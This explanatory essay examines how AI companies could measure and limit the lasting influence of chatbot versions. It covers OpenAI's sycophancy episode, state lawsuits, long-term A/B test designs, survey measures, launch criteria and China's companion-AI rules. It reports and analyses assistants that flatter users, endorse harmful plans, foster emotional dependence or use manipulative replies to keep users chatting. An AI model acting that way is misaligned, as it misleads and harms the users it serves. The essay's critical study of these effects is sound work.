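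OpenAI's changes since then haven't all gone in the same direction, as it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 and more measured three weeks later. Earlier, in October 2025, it added a section to its published rules for model behaviour discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. That month it also introduced tests for emotional reliance and reported that, after work with more than 170 mental health experts, responses falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations had dropped by 65–80%. The October measures address lasting influence more directly than a sycophancy score does.

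There is the least evidence about long-term satisfaction. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but it defined neither. The choice of measure matters because someone who has come to depend on an assistant may be sincerely satisfied with it after six months.

OpenAI also promised to list known limitations when it announces updates. It did so for a voice update in June 2025, but its short notes on tone changes in early 2026 describe only improvements.

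### What court cases could reveal

On 12 June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for internal records on sycophancy, advertising and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The subpoena seems to cover the results of the HH test.

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Arizona claims more specifically that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable in order to maximize the time people spend on it (Fox 10 Phoenix, *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*).

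OpenAI says it doesn't use time spent to judge success, and the employees' account of HH concerns daily returns instead. People who return more often may also spend more time in total, so Arizona could be right about the effect even if it is wrong about the metric. Test reports or launch documents that mention time would help the state prove intent.

In a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and said no system can be perfect. No court had ruled on the allegations when the states filed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). If the cases reach discovery, the states could ask how long the HH test ran, how much more often its users came back, and which of those figures people discussed before the launch.

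## Changing tests to detect and limit lasting influence

Suppose OpenAI had responded to the GPT-4o episode by running longer tests and judging them on daily use. In the earlier invented comparison, the flattering assistant wins a 14-day test and the habit-forming one wins a 60-day test. A longer test therefore reduces the advantage of flattery that wears off, but it also rewards growing dependence. Judging the tests on thumbs-up ratings instead would favor flattery, because those ratings reflect praise much more than habit. To avoid rewarding either, a company has to measure lasting influence separately from the total gain.

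### Giving both groups the same version

Google faced a similar problem with search advertising. More ads bring more clicks at first, but people who see many poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google calls *ads blindness*. If extra ads raised clicks by 20% and blindness later made people 25% less likely to click, Google would get 10% fewer clicks than before (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9).

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why Google failed to measure what users had learned by simply running a long test and tracking the gap between its arms. The time of year and other updates also change the direct effect of extra ads, and even small changes of this kind can hide what users have learned. The researchers found it basically impossible to correct for these changes with a statistical model.

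They added a *post-period* instead, in which both groups get the same version after the test ends. This removes the direct effect, so any remaining difference must come from what the groups experienced during the test. A similar period before the test shows whether the groups started out alike.

Write $Y(\text{past}, \text{present})$ for the average outcome of users with a certain past version and a certain present one. With A for the old version and B for the new one, the post-period measures

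$$L_A = Y(B, A) - Y(A, A).$$

The company has to wait until the test is over, often for months, before it gets this figure. Google therefore also ran a second experiment with version B, in which it drew new users every day from a large pool that normally got A. These users saw B today but had learned their habits from A. Comparing them with people who had used B all along gives

$$L_B = Y(B, B) - Y(A, B),$$

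and the company can calculate this while the test is still running. The gap between the arms of the original test then splits into two parts:

$$Y(B,B) - Y(A,A) = \underbrace{Y(A,B) - Y(A,A)}_{\text{immediate effect}} + \underbrace{Y(B,B) - Y(A,B)}_{\text{learned effect}}$$

Daily redrawing is useful here only alongside a group that keeps the same version. In an example in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024), redrawing users every day gives a more precise estimate once a test runs longer than 11 days, but the paper recommends it only to experimenters who don't need to detect learning. A company that always picked the more precise design would often use daily redrawing alone and be unable to detect dependence.

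Google tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each group, people's willingness to click gradually rose or fell to a new level, depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) judged ads by their relevance and by the quality of the page they led to. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. Over two years, it also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

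They learned this from very few data points, because each one required a study of about three months. They could predict reactions to many changes in the ads system, but found changes to the user interface much harder to understand. A change in an assistant's manner might be just as hard to predict.

### A post-period for an assistant

In an invented example, a company tests four new versions for 60 days, then returns everyone to the current version. One version flatters, one is more accurate, one ends each conversation by suggesting a check-in the next day, and one coaches language learners to practise every day. The table shows the gain in daily use compared with people who kept the current version throughout.

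| Version in the test | Last day of the test | First day after the switch | Four weeks after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| More accurate | 0.75% | 0.75% | 0.05% |
| Daily check-in | 0.75% | 0.75% | 0.39% |
| Language coach | 0.75% | 0.75% | 0.39% |

Nothing changes on the first day because people decide to open an assistant before they see how it answers, whereas they see and click ads on the same page. The gain from accuracy here halves every week as users notice that the answers have got worse, while the habits halve every 30 days. A company that measured daily use right after the switch would therefore mistake three different things for the same lasting influence.

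Four weeks later, the results distinguish accuracy from habit, but they are still identical for the check-in and the language coach. The check-in has taught people to open an app every morning for no particular reason, while the coach has taught them to practise Spanish. Post-period results can show that the assistant changed people, but the company has to find out by other means whether the change was good for them.

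It also needs a very large test. A relative gain of 0.39% on a base of 40% daily use is 0.16 percentage points. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting it from one day's activity takes about 1.6 million users per arm.

The result can also depend on which version everyone gets afterwards. Suppose a company measures messages per visit for a warmer version:

| Version used for the past two months | Messages with the current version | Messages with the warmer version |
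|---|---|---|
| Current | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| Warmer | 9.7 | 11.0 |

At the end of the test, users of the warmer version send 1.0 more message than users of the current one, of which 0.4 is an immediate effect and 0.6 is learned. But if the company then gives everybody the current version, those who had the warmer one send 0.3 fewer messages than the rest. They have got used to warmth and find the current version cold, as some ChatGPT users found GPT-5 when it arrived. A company that measured only this post-period might conclude that the warmer version had weakened people's attachment.

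If an assistant stores notes about its users, people from the two arms don't really get the same version after the switch, because one group's notes come from the old version and the other's from the new one. To avoid this, the company would have to clear or disable the notes, which is itself an unpleasant change for users.

### Cheaper checks and long holdouts

Microsoft looked for a way to detect learning without extra groups. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, compare the gap between the arms in a later period with the gap in the first one. With $T^t$ and $C^t$ for the averages of the new and old versions in period $t$, the estimated learning is

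$$\hat{\delta}_t = (T^t - T^1) - (C^t - C^1).$$

In one test, the Microsoft News homepage replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks rose by 28% on the button and by 4.7% on the whole page, but the gain shrank quickly from day to day, and the decline was statistically significant under the formula (p = 0.0083). The researchers believe people kept clicking because they expected the old button, and then learned that it had changed. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying users.

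This check is also more precise than Google's method when Google's method moves a new group to version B in each period. With ten equal groups and a correlation of 0.5 between a user's behaviour in two periods, the formulas in Sadeghi and colleagues give Google's method five times the variance of the Microsoft check. But the Microsoft check can't separate learning from other reasons for a changing effect. If a homework assistant is tested from August into September, for example, its effect might grow because school has started, even if users haven't formed a habit. A company could use the check on every test and reserve a post-period for versions whose effect is growing.

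A holdout, which keeps some people on an older version for months, can detect influence that builds up over many releases. If eight releases each raise a measure of dependence by the same small amount, the total effect is eight times as large as that of one release, so detecting it takes only a sixty-fourth as many users. The holdout also avoids the problem OpenAI had when it compared one flattering version with another.

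Teams on large platforms already use holdouts to set goals over 6 to 12 months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But Sigerson and colleagues note that holdouts require engineering work and keep a better product from some users. An AI company would also have to keep an old model running. If the other group gets every new release, the holdout measures their combined effect and can't show which release caused it.

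When a company ends a holdout and gives everyone the newest version, it could run a post-period with little extra work by measuring how long the former holdout group takes to behave like other users. A gap that closes in days suggests that the newer versions were simply better or worse to use, while a gap that lasts for months suggests that they changed people's habits.

### Outcomes that engagement metrics leave out

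To judge whether an influence is good, a company needs measures other than usage. Social media platforms have tried many. The table shows how they might work for an assistant, which is partly inference because the platforms used them for feeds and videos.

| Outcome | Main cost | How a company could game it | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality ratings by trained raters or a model | Raters, or checks on the rating model | Train the assistant to please the rater | One answer or conversation |
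| Survey about one conversation | Interrupting users | Choose a question that is easy to score well on | Minutes |
| Delayed survey of regret or benefit | Low response | Ask only people who are still active | Days to months |
| Task success | Checking real results | Count only easy tasks, or accept the user's word | Minutes to weeks |
| Well-being | Very large samples | Report only the average | Weeks to months |
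| Reliance on other people | Repeated surveys | Ask about time with friends but not about whom users confide in | Weeks to years |

**Quality ratings** don't depend on whether the user liked the answer. Google pays people to rate search results by written guidelines, and most platforms at the workshop gave quality scores substantial weight in ranking. Participants generally believed that many such scores raise long-term retention. A rater who reads one conversation can notice that the assistant praised a bad business plan, which OpenAI's sycophancy scores are also meant to detect, but can't see that the user now asks the assistant about everything.

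Surveys about a single item are sent to a random sample of users, whereas thumbs-ups come only from people who choose to give them. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys. Since few people answer, platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. At one platform, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation.

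The wording of the question matters a great deal. Participants had found that answers differed widely between asking whether people liked a post and asking whether it was good for the world. "Worth your time" was such a low bar that most answers were four or five out of five. Cunningham and colleagues also note that a platform can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. An AI company could defend a launch the same way, for example by asking users whether they felt supported when the worry is that they were misled.

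A delayed survey gives people time to find out whether the advice worked. Suppose that 10,000 people follow an assistant's personal advice and 1,000 come to regret it. If half of those 1,000 stop using the assistant and nobody else does, a survey inside the app will find 500 regretful people among 9,500, or 5.3% instead of 10%. A version that kept its regretful users would therefore look worse than one that drove them away. Sending the survey by email avoids some of this problem, but the heaviest users may still be less likely to answer, as in the year-long study of Character.AI users. Any survey of regret will also miss people who don't regret the assistant's influence, such as the man who still blames his brother for their quarrel.

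Task success works best as a measure where someone can check the result, such as whether code runs or a booking exists. If the company counts the whole job as one task, bringing people back with a half-finished job doesn't raise the assistant's score. A question like whether to leave a husband has no agreed result to check.

Well-being is closest to what matters but hardest to measure. Even large ranking changes typically moved broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations in tests of one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes 6,400 answers per arm. A Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between users who got a major ranking change and users held out from it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues warn that results like this don't show that platforms have no effect, partly because an average change of 1% may be a 10% change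 for a tenth of users.

Narrower questions can detect effects that questions about general well-being miss. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative comparison with others fell by 2%, though general well-being did not change. The three-week trial of a sycophantic chatbot found an effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation on whether people would take a personal problem to the chatbot or to friends and family. Detecting an effect of that size takes only about 400 people per arm. Two versions of a real product would differ less than the trial's chatbots did, but even an effect a tenth as large could be detected with about 40,000 people per arm, which a large company could manage.

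A company can also find harm to a few people by looking at the most affected users instead of the average. Researchers working on YouTube's recommender tried to reduce how much unhealthy content the most exposed 5% of users saw. The equivalent for an assistant might be to track the 5% of users who rely on it most for personal decisions.

### Three launch criteria

Even with good measurements, the choice of version depends on how the company combines them. Another invented test compares five candidate versions. Retention is the gain in day-30 retention, in percentage points. Dependence is the rise, in standard deviations, in a survey score for how hard users think it would be to manage without the assistant. Failures are the share of a fixed set of test conversations in which the assistant endorses a plainly harmful plan.

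| Candidate | Retention | Dependence | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering companion | +1.2 | +0.20 | 6% |
| Daily check-in | +1.0 | +0.15 | 1% |
| Language coach | +0.8 | +0.12 | 1% |
| Flattering adviser | +0.6 | +0.03 | 6% |
| More accurate assistant | +0.4 | 0.00 | 1% |

A company that chooses the version with the **highest retention** launches the flattering companion. If it chooses by **retention with a limit on dependence** of 0.10, it launches the flattering adviser, which tells people what they want to hear without making them dependent on it. If it uses a **veto for behavioural failures** above 2%, it launches the daily check-in, whose answers are each acceptable on their own.

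Used alone, each safeguard stops one kind of harm but selects a version that causes the other. Only a company that applies both launches the more accurate assistant, and it gives up two thirds of the available gain in retention. It also rejects the language coach, whose users may be happy to depend on it. A company could make an exception for dependence that users say they want, but people who have come to rely on a flattering companion may say they want that too.

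The limit also needs a rule for uncertainty. Suppose the company blocks a version only if the rise in dependence is statistically significant. With 200 survey answers per arm, the daily check-in would pass about two times in three, so the company would benefit from surveying as few people as possible. The company could instead require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below the limit. The harmless accurate version would then pass only 17% of the time with 200 answers per arm but almost always with 5,000, so the company would have a reason to measure carefully. The check-in would almost never pass.

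The company also has to measure dependence against a fixed older version or a holdout, because a limit of 0.10 per release would allow eight successive increases of 0.09.

A company might keep a version but let users switch off the features that create habits. Few people would probably do so. Internal Meta documents cited in a court case show that only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. Turning off habit-forming features by default would therefore affect far more people than offering a switch.

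### What the law reaches

Xin Yanyan (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares New York's and California's laws on companion chatbots with China's draft rules. On her reading, the two states let users decide what form a relationship with an AI takes and intervene only against extremes such as suicide and self-harm. If she is right, neither law limits a company's freedom to choose chatbot versions by how well they retain users.

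China goes further with its Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, customer service and question-answering tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction, and the firm thinks foreign providers are probably outside the rules. A general-purpose assistant that also comforts lonely users could be hard to classify.

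Several provisions address designs that make users dependent. Article 8 prohibits excessively catering to users in a way that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Article 19 requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and prohibits it from continuing the conversation to keep them there. This seems to cover the manipulative replies some companion apps give when users say goodbye. Article 18 requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, so someone who opens an app for five minutes twenty times a day would never see one.

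Article 10 is the rule closest to the choice of metric. Latham & Watkins summarize it as a ban on designing services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. In the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the Measures (2026), the article bars providers from making these things *service goals*. Under either wording, a company that chooses versions by day-30 retention can say that its goal is retention and that it designed nothing to be addictive. Yet repeated tests can select for dependence without anyone intending it. Article 8 seems to fit such a case better because it concerns what the service does, but a regulator would apparently have to show damage to real relationships as well as dependence.

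Neither article mentions A/B tests, retention or daily active users. Providers must submit a safety assessment when they launch a service, add related features or change it substantially, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service, among other things. Providers don't specifically have to explain how they chose between versions, though a catch-all clause might allow the authorities to ask.

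Where other laws set no penalty, fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and can reach 200,000 yuan if people's lives or health are harmed. These fines are very small for a large company, but the authorities can also suspend new registrations or order it to stop the service.

Some duties begin only when a provider discovers a problem. For example, a provider that finds signs of excessive dependence in a user must remind that user, with a pop-up or something equally prominent, that the replies come from an AI. A company that never measures dependence will discover fewer such users. Article 10 partly counters this by requiring providers to be able to warn of excessive dependence, but it doesn't explicitly require them to look for it when they compare two versions.
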